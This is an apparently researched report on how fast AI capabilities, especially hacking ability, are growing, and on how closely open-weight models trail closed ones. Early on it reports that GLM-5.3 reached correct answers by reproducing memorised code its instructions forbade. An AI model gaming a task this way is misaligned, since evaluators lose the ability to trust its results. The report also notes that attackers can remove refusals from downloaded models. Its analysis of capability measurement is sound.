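There is good evidence that some downloadable models look closer to the leading models on public tests than on private ones. Z.ai placed GLM-5.2's coding ability between Claude Opus 4.7 and 4.8, but CAISI found it significantly worse than the older Opus 4.6 on PortBench, a programming test that CAISI wrote and has not published. GLM-5.2 trailed GPT-5.5 by about six points on SWE-bench Verified, a well-known public test (75.3% to 81.0%), and by about 36 points on PortBench (41.7% to 78.0%). PortBench may simply be harder, which would also spread the scores out, but a model that had seen the public test's answers in training would show the same pattern.

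Irregular found that GLM-5.3 repeatedly reached correct answers by reproducing code it remembered, which its instructions forbade. *Open-weight AI model GLM-5.3 cheated its way to correct answers* (Pogorelec, 2026) describes these tests as separate from Irregular's attack scenarios, so the cheating doesn't cast direct doubt on the three completed attacks, but it is a reason to distrust any test that checks only the final answer.

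AISI, on the other hand, thinks its July setup slightly underestimated the open models, because it made no special effort to get the best out of them. Attackers who download a model can write better tools for it, retrain it on hacking problems and remove its refusals. The comparison with American models also puts the open ones at a disadvantage, because evaluators usually switch off the closed models' outer safeguards, which ordinary customers can't do. A criminal choosing between the two kinds of model would therefore find a smaller gap than the scores imply.

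For hacking, the private tests matter most. K3.1 Pro was competitive with Mythos 5 on the new ranges that AISI built itself. Lee (2026), in *Open-weight AI models can exploit the patch gap*, tested real software and found that GLM-5.3 could turn published security fixes into working exploits before users had received the update, at roughly $1,000 a case. Benchmark scores probably exaggerate how close open models are in general, but the evidence for a lag of under a year in hacking looks solid.

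### Why abilities spread

Developers learn from one another's published work. For instance, DeepSeek's January 2025 paper on its R1 model explained how to improve a model's reasoning by rewarding correct answers, so other developers could use the method without repeating DeepSeek's failed experiments. Published weights help other developers even more, because they can start from the finished model.

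Much of the recent progress came from post-training, the training a model receives after it has learned from an initial mass of text and code. Z.ai said that GLM-5.3 uses the same base model as GLM-5.2, which came out two months earlier, and that "scaling post-training is all we did" (quoted in noze's *GLM-5.3*, 2026). Moonshot likewise built K3.1 Pro by giving K3 much more post-training. So a developer with a good base model doesn't have to train a new one from scratch to catch up, and neither does anyone who downloads the base and can afford the extra training.

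Another route is distillation, training a model on the outputs of a stronger one. A White House memo of 23 April accused foreign developers of doing this covertly and argued that the resulting models match the originals only "on select benchmarks". Kimi K3 fitted this description, and The Decoder suggested that Anthropic's filters were the reason. They block advanced hacking requests, so Claude's answers would contain few examples of exploit building for K3 to learn from.

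Lebovic (2026), in *Chinese models are sometimes better, even if they're distilled*, disagreed with the memo a day later, citing the hacking ability of GLM-5.1, an earlier Z.ai model, as a counterexample. Later events mostly support Lebovic. Only invited users had access to Mythos Preview, so Z.ai is unlikely to have collected many of its answers, yet GLM-5.3 came close to Mythos Preview in Anthropic's tests. Distillation may still explain some of the general ability of Chinese models, but it doesn't seem to limit their hacking ability.

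The cost of reaching a given level of ability also keeps falling, so poorer developers can build what only the richest could build a few months earlier, and more people can run it. Johnson (2026) reported in *AI’s ‘middle class’ has gotten dramatically better at hacking* that researchers were increasingly worried about cheaper, more efficient models as well as frontier models. Each successful K3.1 Pro run in AISI's tests cost about $42.

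### What could widen the lag

People who expect Chinese developers to fall behind usually cite a shortage of advanced chips. Pukar Hamal, who runs the security company SecurityPal AI, told Axios in June that China lacked both the "bleeding-edge chips" and the data for a competitive frontier model. So far the lag has narrowed despite the shortage. The shortage could matter more if the next large gains require far more computing power, because efficient post-training can improve an old base model only up to a point.

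Chips also limit who can run a model after downloading it. K3.1 Pro has about three trillion weights. Even compressed to half a byte each, they would fill about 1.5 terabytes of memory, so most attackers would have to rent specialised machines. GLM-5.3 is roughly a tenth of the size, with 320 billion weights.

Developers could also stop publishing weights, but in 2026 they showed only small signs of caution. Z.ai held back GLM-5.3's weights for two weeks while it tested and strengthened its safety controls (Axios, *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking*, 2026). It then released the weights under a licence that lets anyone use and modify them (*GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*). Moonshot went further with K3.1 Pro and cut hacking data before releasing the weights (Constantin, *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills*, 2026). The model still matched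 Mythos 5 and refused none of AISI's tasks. It might have been stronger without the cut, but it could still take over a network with basic protections.

One cautious developer can't do much to widen the lag while others keep publishing their weights. In *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, Raschka (2026) measured how many days open-weight models took to match earlier closed models' scores. Kimi K3.1 Pro took 93 days and Amazon's Ergo took 177. On that measure, the lag would have been at most about six months even if every Chinese developer had kept its weights private.

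Demand gives Chinese developers a reason to keep releasing open-weight models. AsiaOne reported that such models have become popular with developers and companies worldwide because they are easy to modify and cheaper to use. The AI Security Institute noted that a company can also run an open-weight model privately, so none of its data goes back to the developer, and that the developer cannot later change or withdraw the model.

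A government worried about depending on Chinese suppliers could bar its contractors from using Chinese models, or support open models made at home. Neither measure would do much to limit the spread of hacking ability. Criminals could still use a copy of GLM-5.3, and attackers could download a capable American open model as easily as a Chinese one.

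## How fast are AI abilities growing, and how well can the growth be measured?

If open-weight models stay four to seven months behind, how dangerous they are next year depends on how fast the leading closed models are improving now. The usual measure of ability is the time horizon, which is how long a human expert would need for the longest tasks that a model completes at a stated success rate. In early 2026, time horizons were doubling every four to five months in both hacking and software engineering, by the best estimates. Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then did too well for the tests to measure them accurately. Growth is fast on nearly every measure, but nobody knows the rate precisely, and a model can score very high without being able to do a professional's job.

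### How a time horizon works

METR, a research non-profit in Berkeley, introduced the method in March 2025 for software tasks, and the AI Security Institute (AISI) adapted it for hacking. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes the procedure:

1. Time human experts. METR hires professionals with about five years of experience on average and asks them to finish each task as quickly as they can. The task's length is the geometric mean of the successful times (for two people, the square root of the product), which keeps one very slow person from distorting the result.
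2. Run the model on the same tasks. METR makes six attempts at each, and a program marks every attempt as a success or a failure. Reviewers then look for successes that the model got by cheating.
3. Fit a curve to success against task length. METR uses the logistic curve, ln(p / (1 − p)) = α − β log₂ t. Here p is the chance of success and t is the human time. Better models have a higher α, and β sets how quickly success falls as tasks get longer.
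4. Read off the length at which the curve crosses the chosen success rate, usually 50% or 80%.

Suppose a model has a 50% chance of success on two-hour tasks, and its odds of success double each time the task length halves (the equation gives this when β is about 0.69). Its odds are then 2 to 1 on one-hour tasks and 4 to 1, or 80%, on half-hour tasks. Its 50% horizon is therefore two hours, and its 80% horizon is 30 minutes. Comparing two horizons makes sense only if they use the same success rate.

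A two-hour horizon refers to tasks that take people two hours. Models usually finish the tasks they can do several times faster. The 50% success rate is an average across tasks, and a model's chance on a particular task can be much higher or lower. GPT-5, which had a 50% horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes, always succeeded at about a third of tasks of 90 minutes to three hours, always failed at another third and had mixed results on the rest. The people METR times are also new to the material, so an employee who already knew the code would finish a two-hour task in less time.

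### How fast the horizon is growing

If the horizon doubles at a steady rate, its length after t months is H(t) = H₀ × 2^(t/d), where H₀ is the length at the start and d is the doubling time in months.

The AI Security Institute (AISI) has cut its estimate of the doubling time for AI hacking abilities from roughly eight months to 4.7 months. The earlier figure, from November 2025, appeared in AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, and AISI described it as an upper bound. AISI revised the estimate in February 2026 and reported the change in May. The new figure covers the period since late 2024, when developers began releasing reasoning models, which work through a problem in writing before they answer.

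Forecasts based on doubling times of 8 and 4.7 months soon diverge. AISI put the 80% horizon of Claude Sonnet 4.5, an Anthropic model from September 2025, at 16 minutes. With an eight-month doubling time, the horizon would be about 45 minutes after one year (16 × 2^(12/8)) and about two hours after two years. With a 4.7-month doubling time, it would be about 94 minutes after one year (16 × 2^(12/4.7)) and about nine hours after two.

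At one doubling every 4.7 months, the time horizon would have grown from Sonnet 4.5's 16 minutes to about 39 minutes by the time Mythos Preview arrived, about six months later. Reaching eight hours would have taken about 23 months. AISI's hacking suite had six tasks that it estimated would take an expert more than eight hours, and Mythos Preview completed all six on every attempt. GPT-5.5 completed five of the six on every attempt, and also solved the last one every time once AISI removed a limit on how much text the model could use. AISI could not say whether the two models were a one-off break from the trend or the start of a faster one.

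METR's measurements of software tasks also point to faster growth in recent years. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) estimated a doubling time of 196 days for models since 2019, 131 days for models since 2023, and 89 days for models since 2024. AISI used METR's data on the 80% horizon, starting in late 2024, to calculate a doubling time of 4.2 months without Mythos Preview and 4 months with it.

| Tasks | Period covered | Success rate | Doubling time | Growth in one year | Source |
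|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Software | Since 2019 | 50% | 196 days | 3.6 times | METR |
| Software | Since 2023 | 50% | 131 days | 6.9 times | METR |
| Software | Since 2024 | 50% | 89 days | 17 times | METR |
| Software | Since late 2024 | 80% | 4.2 months | 7.2 times | AI Security Institute, from METR's data |
| Hacking | Since 2023 | 50% and 80% | 8 months | 2.8 times | AISI |
| Hacking | Since late 2024 | 80% | 4.7 months | 5.9 times | AI Security Institute |

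Two organisations got similar figures, 4.2 and 4.7 months, from different tasks, which is encouraging. The 89-day figure is less certain, because METR published no confidence interval for it and an update to the set of tasks had just shortened it from 109 days.

METR added an early version of Mythos Preview to its time-horizon chart in May, with a warning that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable. On 20 November it published a new assessment with much longer tasks and more open-ended ones. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) concluded in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that the abilities that matter for AI research were growing fast and becoming harder to measure. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reported that some of these abilities were still growing exponentially, so the fast growth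 did not end with the spring models.

### What could be wrong with the estimates

The upper end of AISI's scale depends on just six tasks. A model that could do 80% of all eight-hour hacking tasks would complete all six in a random set of six about a quarter of the time, and one that could do 60% would do so about one time in 20. Mythos Preview's perfect record is therefore good evidence that it can do most tasks of this length, but it doesn't prove that the model's 80% horizon is above eight hours or show how far above it might be.

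Human timings are also scarce, especially for long tasks. AISI timed experts on just over a third of its hacking tasks and relied on experts' guesses for the rest. METR had timed people on only 5 of its 31 software tasks of eight hours or more. Nguyen and Fithian (2026) found in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* that 29% of the tasks in METR's whole suite had no valid human timing.

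Errors in the human timings distort the horizons much more than the doubling time. If every task really takes an expert twice as long as recorded, then every model's horizon is twice as long as reported, but the doubling time stays the same. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026), a reanalysis of METR's data by a pseudonymous writer on the forum LessWrong, found that plausible timing errors could move the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. The doubling time moved by less than 10% in every version of the analysis.

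METR may have given the hardest tasks to its strongest people, which could still change the doubling time. ErnestScribbler did not have the data to check. If METR did this, the recorded times for long tasks are shorter than a typical expert would need. Recent models, the ones that can do long tasks, would then have longer horizons than METR reported, and growth would be faster than it looks.

AISI's token limit probably also makes growth look slower. It allowed each model 2.5 million tokens per task, compared with up to 100 million on its simulated networks. Recent models gain the most from extra tokens, so the limit lowers their scores more than those of earlier models. Without the limit, success rates were so high that AISI could not calculate a horizon. With it, results are comparable across models but understate what an attacker using more tokens could do.

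Both organisations also fit their trends to few models, but AISI's 4.7-month estimate stayed between 4.1 and 5.0 months when any single model was left out.

The choice of tasks matters more. In January METR added 73 tasks, removed 15 and changed 53 others. Its estimate for one version of GPT-4 fell by 57% and its estimate for GPT-5 rose by 55%, although neither model had changed. These and similar shifts for other models cut the estimated doubling time since 2023 from 165 days to 131. METR thinks the new set is better, but it has no strict rule for which tasks belong in it, and another reasonable set would give a different rate.

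The hardest problem to fix is that models now succeed at almost every task in the tests. To find where a model's success rate drops to 80%, evaluators need tasks at which it fails. AISI's longest hacking task takes an expert 12 hours, and Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 hardly failed at anything. METR had the same problem earlier in the year with Claude Opus 4.6. Cotra, who works at METR, reports in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (2026) that the model's 50% horizon was about 12 hours, with a 95% confidence interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. The top of that range is more than 12 times the bottom, which is over a year of progress at a doubling time of 4.2 months. Evaluators could therefore hardly use the estimate to tell a slightly better model from a dramatically better one.

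Some doublings of task length may be harder than others. METR's logistic curve assumes that each doubling adds the same amount of difficulty for a model. Nguyen and Fithian dropped this assumption and re-estimated the difficulty of all 228 tasks from the results of 26 models. Difficulty rose steadily with human time except between about 2 and 30 minutes, where it hardly rose at all. A model therefore needs to improve much less to go from 3 minutes to 30 than from 30 minutes to five hours, though both are tenfold increases. If AISI's hacking tasks follow the same pattern, a model at 16 minutes, like Sonnet 4.5, could reach half an hour with little real improvement. This could explain a small part of the jump to Mythos Preview, but not the part above 30 minutes.

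### The Epoch Capabilities Index

Epoch AI's *Epoch Capabilities Index* measures general ability without timing people on tasks. It combines many benchmarks into one scale, using a statistical method called item-response theory. The method assumes that each model has a single level of ability and each benchmark a level of difficulty, and that a model's expected score depends on the gap between the two. Epoch AI then finds the levels that best fit all the known scores. An old model can therefore be compared with a new one even if they were tested on different benchmarks, as long as other models were tested on both.

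The drawback is that a point on the index has no everyday meaning. The scale is fixed by two scores, 130 for Claude 3.5 Sonnet, from 2024, and 150 for GPT-5, from August 2025, and all other scores are relative to these.

Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) found that progress had sped up on the index, METR's horizon and a set of mathematics tests, and that reasoning models were improving about two to three times as fast as other models. It found no speed-up on a fourth measure, WeirdML, a set of unusual programming problems. WeirdML gives models only five tries and no outside tools, and developers have not focused on those conditions in training.

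By May the index was rising by about 15.5 points a year, up from about 8 before 2024, according to *Epoch AI May 2026 Data*, a second-hand account by Tech Jack Solutions. Later scores suggest that growth has not slowed. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026) reported in *The Epoch Brief* that Claude Fable 5.2 set a record of 174 in November, above the trend for earlier reasoning models. The rise from GPT-5's 150 to 174 took 15 months, a rate of about 19 points a year.

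That last figure is rough because it uses only two models and Epoch AI changed its method in between. *Updating the ECI methodology to use a Bayesian model* (Barry, 2026) introduced a version with better estimates of uncertainty five days before Fable 5.2 came out. Scores also move by a point or two as new results come in. Claude Fable 5.1 had a score of 164 when *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* (Lee) compared it with OpenAI's model, and 166 by late October, according to *The Epoch Brief* (Mantell and Stewart, 2026). Two points equal about six weeks of progress at the May rate.

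Models with similar overall scores can also differ in particular skills, which a single number doesn't show. In Lee's comparison, GPT-6 Astra led Fable 5.1 overall by 166 to 164 and set a record of 170 on mathematics, but it trailed on software engineering by 164 to 167. Someone worried about hacking would care more about the software engineering score.

The index rises roughly in a straight line while time horizons rise exponentially, even though both describe many of the same models. The difference comes mostly from the units. If METR plotted the number of doublings instead of the number of hours, its exponential would also become a straight line. Lewis (2026) argues in *General capability* that no measure of AI ability has units of equal size, as degrees Celsius are, so phrases like "exponential improvement" and "a big leap" have no clear meaning. He is right about the units, and a straight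 line or a curve alone does not show that AI is speeding up. But the objection doesn't affect concrete results, such as the fact that models in 2026 can complete an eight-hour hacking task that models in 2023 could not.

### Do higher scores mean more useful models?

In mathematics, the scores reflect real ability. FrontierMath is a benchmark of very hard problems run by Epoch AI, and its top level is Tier 4. When that tier launched in July 2025, the best score was about 5%, according to QbitAI's *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* (2026). In September 2026, GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6% and Epoch AI declared the tier saturated, according to Latent Space, a newsletter for AI engineers. By then the model had also helped to solve long-standing open problems, according to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra*. It could not have been trained on the answers to those problems, because nobody had solved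 them before.

Epoch AI's staff got much less impressive results when they tried to automate their own work. In *We tried to automate Epoch*, Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026) gave six models 11 of the organisation's normal tasks, such as designing graphics and planning research projects, and graded the output by the standard they apply to people. The top models, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, averaged 65%.

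The November round also included newer models. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reports that none of the six models met the employee standard on any task. The models reused existing ideas, settled for their first attempt and struggled to pick out the main findings. They also preferred their own work to better work by people. However, two Claude models reached the level of a paid contractor at analysing a data centre. Fable 5.2 averaged 82% and GPT-6.2 Astra 65%, though their scores on the Epoch Capabilities Index are roughly equal. This 17-point gap is good evidence that the index misses much of what makes a model useful at work.

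These results are compatible with continued growth in practical ability. If the grading stayed the same, Anthropic's best score rose from 65% to 82% in about a month. OpenAI's best score did not change. Latent Space's writers, another group of early users, were much more enthusiastic about GPT-6 Astra. They used more than 20 billion tokens on their own practical tasks and judged it a fully capable AI engineer. Software engineers and research staff may both be right about their own work, since programs are much easier to check than research plans.

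Hong and colleagues give three reasons why AI models do better on benchmarks than in practical work. Test designers choose questions that separate new models from old ones, but those questions may not separate models from people. Designers also prefer tasks that a computer can grade. Finally, developers sometimes train their models for the tests.

METR's results support the second reason. The models it tested did worse on messy tasks than on tidy ones, and their performance dropped substantially when people, rather than a program, judged the whole result. In the November assessment, METR asked models to design new tests of AI, and its staff found none of them useful. The models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Much of the recent progress came from reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for correct results and works best when a computer can check those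 results immediately.

Hacking is one of the easiest abilities to train and test, because an exploit either gives the attacker control of the machine or it doesn't. Developers can train models on exploits, and evaluators can grade them, without relying on subjective judgment. The gap between test scores and real ability is therefore probably smaller for hacking than for planning research. Some gap will remain because AISI's hacking tasks lack the defenders that a real target has.

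A model with a long horizon can still be unreliable. If the logistic curve held at very high success rates, the model that succeeds half the time on two-hour tasks would succeed 99% of the time only on tasks of little more than a minute. METR does not publish 99% horizons because measuring them would require many more very short tasks, and a few broken ones could distort the result. It expects the 99% horizon to grow at a similar rate to the 50% and 80% horizons, since those two have grown at similar rates.

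An attacker who can try an attack on 50 companies may need only one success, while a bank that lets a model repair its payment software needs the repair to work every time. A very capable but unreliable model is therefore more useful for attack than for defence, unless people check its work before using it.

### Why a fitted curve is not a forecast

METR fits an exponential because, for models up to March 2025, it matched the data much better than a straight line or a hyperbola, a curve that reaches infinity on a fixed date. But METR can't rule out an S-shaped curve that eventually levels off, because the early part of such a curve looks just like an exponential. Fitting an S-shaped curve now wouldn't help, because tiny changes in the data would move the predicted ceiling enormously.

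Epoch AI compared eight types of curve by fitting each to early results and checking how well it predicted later ones. Two straight lines, one for reasoning models and one for all other models, did best overall on the three measures where progress had sped up. Several curves that keep accelerating did almost as well, so Epoch AI could not settle on one growth rate, and curves that fit past results similarly can give very different forecasts.

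Even people who accept that growth is exponential have to choose which period to fit. METR estimated the 50% horizon of Claude Opus 4.5, released in November 2025, at 320 minutes. At the rate METR's results page gives for the period since 2019, the best horizon two years later would be about 70 hours, or not quite two working weeks. At the rate the same page gives for the period since 2024, it would be nearly 1,600 hours, or about nine months of full-time work.

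These calculations don't explain why the horizon grows. Nguyen and Fithian point out that METR estimates each horizon without using the model's release date. The exponential appears only when METR plots the horizons against those dates, so it is an observed pattern, and no theory implies that it must continue. AISI warned that its own curve was neither a prediction nor a law. By April, progress was already much faster than the curve it fitted in February had implied, and future progress could instead be slower than expected.

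A better forecast starts from what has been driving the growth. *METR Time Horizons*, a forum post written after METR's January update, put the horizon's growth at about tenfold a year but predicted that it would slow in 2026 or 2027, because developers had been rapidly raising the share of their computing budget that goes to reinforcement learning and could not keep doing so once that share was large. The 2026 results show little sign of a slowdown so far, but the reinforcement learning share is still worth watching. Even without knowing what drives the growth, it is more sensible to bet that the trend will continue for another few months than that it will stop tomorrow. The further ahead the forecast goes, the more it depends on whether developers can keep supplying the computing power, data and better methods that produced the earlier gains.

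## Why would stronger models keep arriving?

A developer can make a model stronger by training it with more computing power, finding methods that use that power more efficiently, adding training after the first stage, or letting the model compute for longer on each task. Most of these inputs were still growing fast in 2026, and AI models had begun to do much of the work of building their successors. Both are reasons to expect stronger models without extrapolating from past gains in capability. How quickly stronger models will arrive is less certain, because efficiency may be the biggest of these inputs and is very hard to measure.

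### Computing power for training

Training compute is the total number of calculations used to train a model. Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* (2026) estimates that training compute for the leading language models has grown about fivefold a year since 2020, with a 90% confidence interval of fourfold to sixfold. Developers used more chips at once, ran them for longer and bought better ones.

Most of the growth came from spending more money. Training costs have risen 3.5-fold a year, while AI chip performance per dollar has improved by about 49% a year since 2023. Multiplying 3.5 by 1.49 gives about 5.2, which roughly accounts for the fivefold growth.

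Few companies with closed models publish their training compute, so there is little evidence on it since early 2025. Figures for companies' total computing power also show rapid growth, however. OpenAI's grew about fourfold a year through 2025, according to Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026). In November 2026, Epoch AI's *Data Insights* estimated that spending on computing was growing fourfold a year at Anthropic and threefold at OpenAI.

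These totals also cover research and customers' requests. In 2024 most of OpenAI's computing went to experiments, according to Epoch AI's *Top 10 data insights and Gradient Updates of 2025*. A company that buys more chips can therefore train bigger models and test more ideas for improving training.

### More efficient methods

Better algorithms and training data let developers train equally capable models with less compute. If efficiency triples every year, a model that takes nine units of compute to train today will take three next year and one the year after.

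Estimates of the rate vary widely. *The Price of Progress* (2025) estimated about threefold a year from the falling prices of open models, after adjusting for cheaper chips. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, guessed about fourfold in 2025, as quoted in *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* (2026). Gundlach, in *Measuring the Dark Energy of AI Progress*, found only about 1.6-fold with data and model size held fixed. MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* suggested the rate might be 60-fold, based on the least compute that any model had needed to reach a given level of ability.

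These studies measure different things. Gundlach's figure leaves out improvements in data, which may be the largest source of progress. In Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress*, Anson Ho reviewed the evidence and guessed that progress across all stages of training is tenfold a year, with an 80% chance that the true rate lies between twofold and 50-fold. Ho's guess is the most useful figure here because it covers better data and later training as well as better algorithms.

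### Effective compute

Effective compute is training compute multiplied by the efficiency of training methods. If training compute grows fourfold in a year and efficiency grows threefold, effective compute grows twelvefold. A developer can then train a model that would have taken twelve times the previous year's compute with the previous year's methods.

If compute grows fivefold a year and efficiency grows tenfold, as Ho estimates, effective compute grows 50-fold a year. With the same growth in compute, Ho's range for efficiency would put the result anywhere from tenfold to 250-fold. The table shows how the result changes with each input.

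| Case | Training compute per year | Efficiency per year | Effective compute per year | Time to grow 100-fold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simple illustration | 4× | 3× | 12× | 22 months |
| Current estimates | 5× | 10× | 50× | 14 months |
| Slower efficiency gains | 5× | 3× | 15× | 20 months |
| Training runs stop getting longer | 3.6× | 10× | 36× | 15 months |
| Training compute stalls | 1× | 10× | 10× | 24 months |
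| Efficiency stalls | 5× | 1× | 5× | 34 months |

One of these stalls may be close. Epoch AI's *Longest training run* found that training runs have been getting about 1.4 times longer each year and that runs longer than about nine months don't make economic sense. Developers should reach that limit around 2027. Unless they compensate by using more chips, growth in training compute would fall from fivefold to about 3.6-fold a year, which would delay a 100-fold gain by little more than a month.

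The table overstates how much progress would continue if training compute stopped growing, because it treats the inputs as independent. Some methods help more at larger scale. Ho describes an experiment that compared the Transformer, the design behind today's language models, with an older design called the LSTM. The Transformer was 6.3 times as efficient in a small training run and 26 times as efficient in a run with 30 times the compute. A developer whose computing power stopped growing would also miss some of these efficiency gains.

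However, some evidence suggests that progress can continue even when training compute stops growing. Epoch AI's *AI software progress* notes that OpenAI used less training compute for GPT-5 than for the earlier GPT-4.5. Ho wrote in February 2026 that abilities had improved over the previous year without much growth in training compute, and thought better data was the most likely reason.

### Why progress needs exponential growth in computing

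Researchers describe the benefit of more compute with a scaling law:

loss = a + b × C^(−α)

The loss measures how badly a model predicts the next piece of text, so lower is better. C is training compute, and a is the loss that would remain however much compute the developer used. Researchers find a, b and α by training models of different sizes and fitting the curve to the results.

The second term, b × C^(−α), is the avoidable error. If α is 0.1, cutting the avoidable error by 10% takes about 2.9 times as much compute, because 0.9^(−1/0.1) is about 2.9. Cutting the remaining avoidable error by another 10% multiplies the compute by 2.9 again. Ten such cuts would remove about 65% of the avoidable error and take about 38,000 times the original compute.

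A developer that added the same amount of compute every year would therefore make less and less progress. If compute grows by a constant factor each year, the avoidable error shrinks by a constant percentage. With α at 0.1, fivefold annual growth cuts the error by about 15% a year. More efficient methods act like extra compute. If they raised the growth in effective compute to 50-fold a year, the error would shrink by about 32% a year.

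The top score on the Epoch Capabilities Index has risen in a straight line since September 2024, by 14 points a year, as we should expect if every tenfold increase in effective compute adds the same number of points. If effective compute is growing 50-fold a year, each tenfold increase adds about eight points. If training compute stalled but efficiency kept growing tenfold a year, the index would therefore still rise by about eight points a year. This estimate is rough because the efficiency figure is so uncertain.

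The scaling law forecasts how well a model will predict text, but not which practical skills come with a given improvement, so we can't use it to forecast when a model will learn to build exploits.

### Reinforcement learning and more computing per task

OpenAI scaled up the first stage of training about a million-fold between GPT-1 and GPT-4, according to the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models*. Growth in that stage then slowed, and developers turned to reinforcement learning on finished base models.

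SemiAnalysis' *RL environments and RL for science* reports that OpenAI built o1, o3 and its GPT-5 series on one base model, GPT-4o, and that later training alone produced 18 months of gains. Z.ai's GLM-5.3 and Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro improved in the same way, so at least three developers have made large gains without a new base model.

No reliable growth rate exists for this input, because companies publish too little about how much computing they use for it. However, the gains are predictable enough to plan around. *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs* (2025) fitted an S-shaped curve to the early part of training, and a run of 100,000 GPU-hours (hours of work by one AI chip) closely followed the prediction. A developer can therefore check whether a method is likely to work at scale before paying for the full run, though the curve eventually levels off.

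Reinforcement learning also teaches models to use extra computing power well when they run. A model with a larger budget can write out more reasoning, try more approaches and correct more mistakes. GPT-5.5, like Mythos Preview, was still improving when it reached the token limit in the AI Security Institute's April tests. Ord, in *How Well Does Reinforcement Learning Scale?*, estimated that matching the gain from running a model with 100 times more computing power would take about 10,000 times more reinforcement learning. Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden* replied that the data behind this estimate are limited and that the cost of reaching a given level of ability falls fast.

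The world's capacity to run AI agents grew 4.6-fold in a year, while raw computing capacity grew 2.6-fold, according to Epoch AI. *The Price of Progress* found that the price of achieving a given benchmark score has been falling five- to tenfold a year. GPT-6 Astra's typical attack on the Zero Energy network cost $429. If hacking follows the same price trend, that attack would cost between $43 and $86 a year later. An attacker with a fixed budget could therefore do more each year even if no developer released a stronger model.

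### AI models that help to build AI models

The best evidence that AI speeds up AI research comes from METR, which spent 11 weeks at Anthropic between August and October 2026, reviewing data on released and unreleased models and interviewing about 15 employees. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports METR's estimate that Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks at about twice its previous pace. METR was confident that faster growth in training compute did not explain the speed-up, and tentatively attributed about 80% of it to AI assistance. On that estimate, Anthropic would have progressed at about 1.2 times its old pace without AI assistance.

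METR's estimate of the speed-up ranged from 1.1-fold to 2.9-fold depending on how it analysed the benchmarks, and fell to 1.4-fold when it included other companies' models. Anthropic also redacted much of the most informative evidence. We can therefore be more confident that there was a speed-up than about how large it was.

Anthropic's view changed during the autumn. When it released Claude Fable 5.1, Anthropic judged that the model's effect on its research was "in line with current trends". In November it wrote in a filing for its stock-market listing that it "may imminently meet" its threshold for dramatic acceleration (quoted in Cotra, 2026, *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*). The threshold is progress at twice the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much to the research. Cotra, who works at METR but did not work on its assessment, thinks Anthropic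 has already met the threshold.

The companies' internal figures show that coding is one part of the work that has sped up. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that Claude wrote more than 80% of the code the company added in May 2026. The typical engineer added eight times as much code per day as in 2024, though Anthropic says this almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity. In a more informative test, Anthropic asks each new Claude model to speed up the code that trains a small AI model. Claude Opus 4 made the code about three times as fast in May 2025, and Mythos Preview made it about 52 times as fast in April 2026. A skilled researcher would need four to eight hours to make it four times as fast.

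In that test, people chose the goal and the measure of success, a part of research where models are still weak. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) found a similar weakness. By mid-August the company's agents were doing 3.1 workdays of work for each workday by a human researcher, but they did very little high-level planning. People also had to step in at least once in more than half of the four- to eight-hour tasks the agents completed.

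*AI is already massively speeding up AI research* (Linch, 2026) points out that AI assistance doesn't by itself give a company more data or more chips for experiments, so doubling overall progress requires much more than doubling the speed of the research work. Bogaart and colleagues summarise a further argument, by the economist Philip Trammell, that coordination limits how many workers, human or artificial, can usefully share a research project.

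If doubling total research effort more than doubles efficiency, each improvement could lead to a larger or faster one, even without more chips. If efficiency less than doubles, the effect fades. Some published estimates are above this threshold and others are below it, and Epoch AI's Ho thinks limited computing power makes runaway growth less likely. Even without runaway growth, AI assistance can keep stronger models coming.

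### Is hacking skill a by-product of general progress?

After testing GPT-5.5, the AI Security Institute (AISI) argued that models that are more capable in general will probably also be better at hacking. An attacker has to read unfamiliar code, reason about how its parts interact and keep working through a long series of steps. Developers train models to do all of this because ordinary customers pay for it. Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation* reports AISI's conclusion that if hacking skill comes from this training, further gains in hacking could follow quickly.

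Anthropic says it did not train Mythos Preview specifically to hack, which supports the argument. *Claude Mythos Preview Raises Security Worries* goes further, saying that Anthropic did not train it on security-related tasks. Even if Anthropic's own statement is true, the model could have learned from security material in its general training data, or from fixing bugs, which is close to finding vulnerabilities. Outsiders can't inspect the data to check.

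Mythos Preview's other scores fit the by-product argument. Digital Watch's *Claude Mythos Preview sets new benchmark for AI capability* reports that the model scored 82.0% on Terminal-Bench 2.0, a test of running a computer through typed commands. That was 16.6 points above Claude Opus 4.6. Its general and hacking skills therefore improved together, though this alone doesn't prove that one caused the other.

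Other developers' models, such as GPT-5.5, are a stronger test. Kimi K3.1 Pro matched Mythos 5 even though Moonshot had cut the model's hacking data. We'd expect this if much of the skill comes from general training.

The strongest counterexample is the earlier Kimi K3, which did well on some general benchmarks but was far behind the leading American models at building exploits. General ability and exploit building therefore don't always improve at the same rate. This makes the by-product argument a better guide to whether a developer will eventually get a model that is good at hacking than to when. A developer that deliberately trains its model to hack could get one sooner.

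### Competition and hardware already on order

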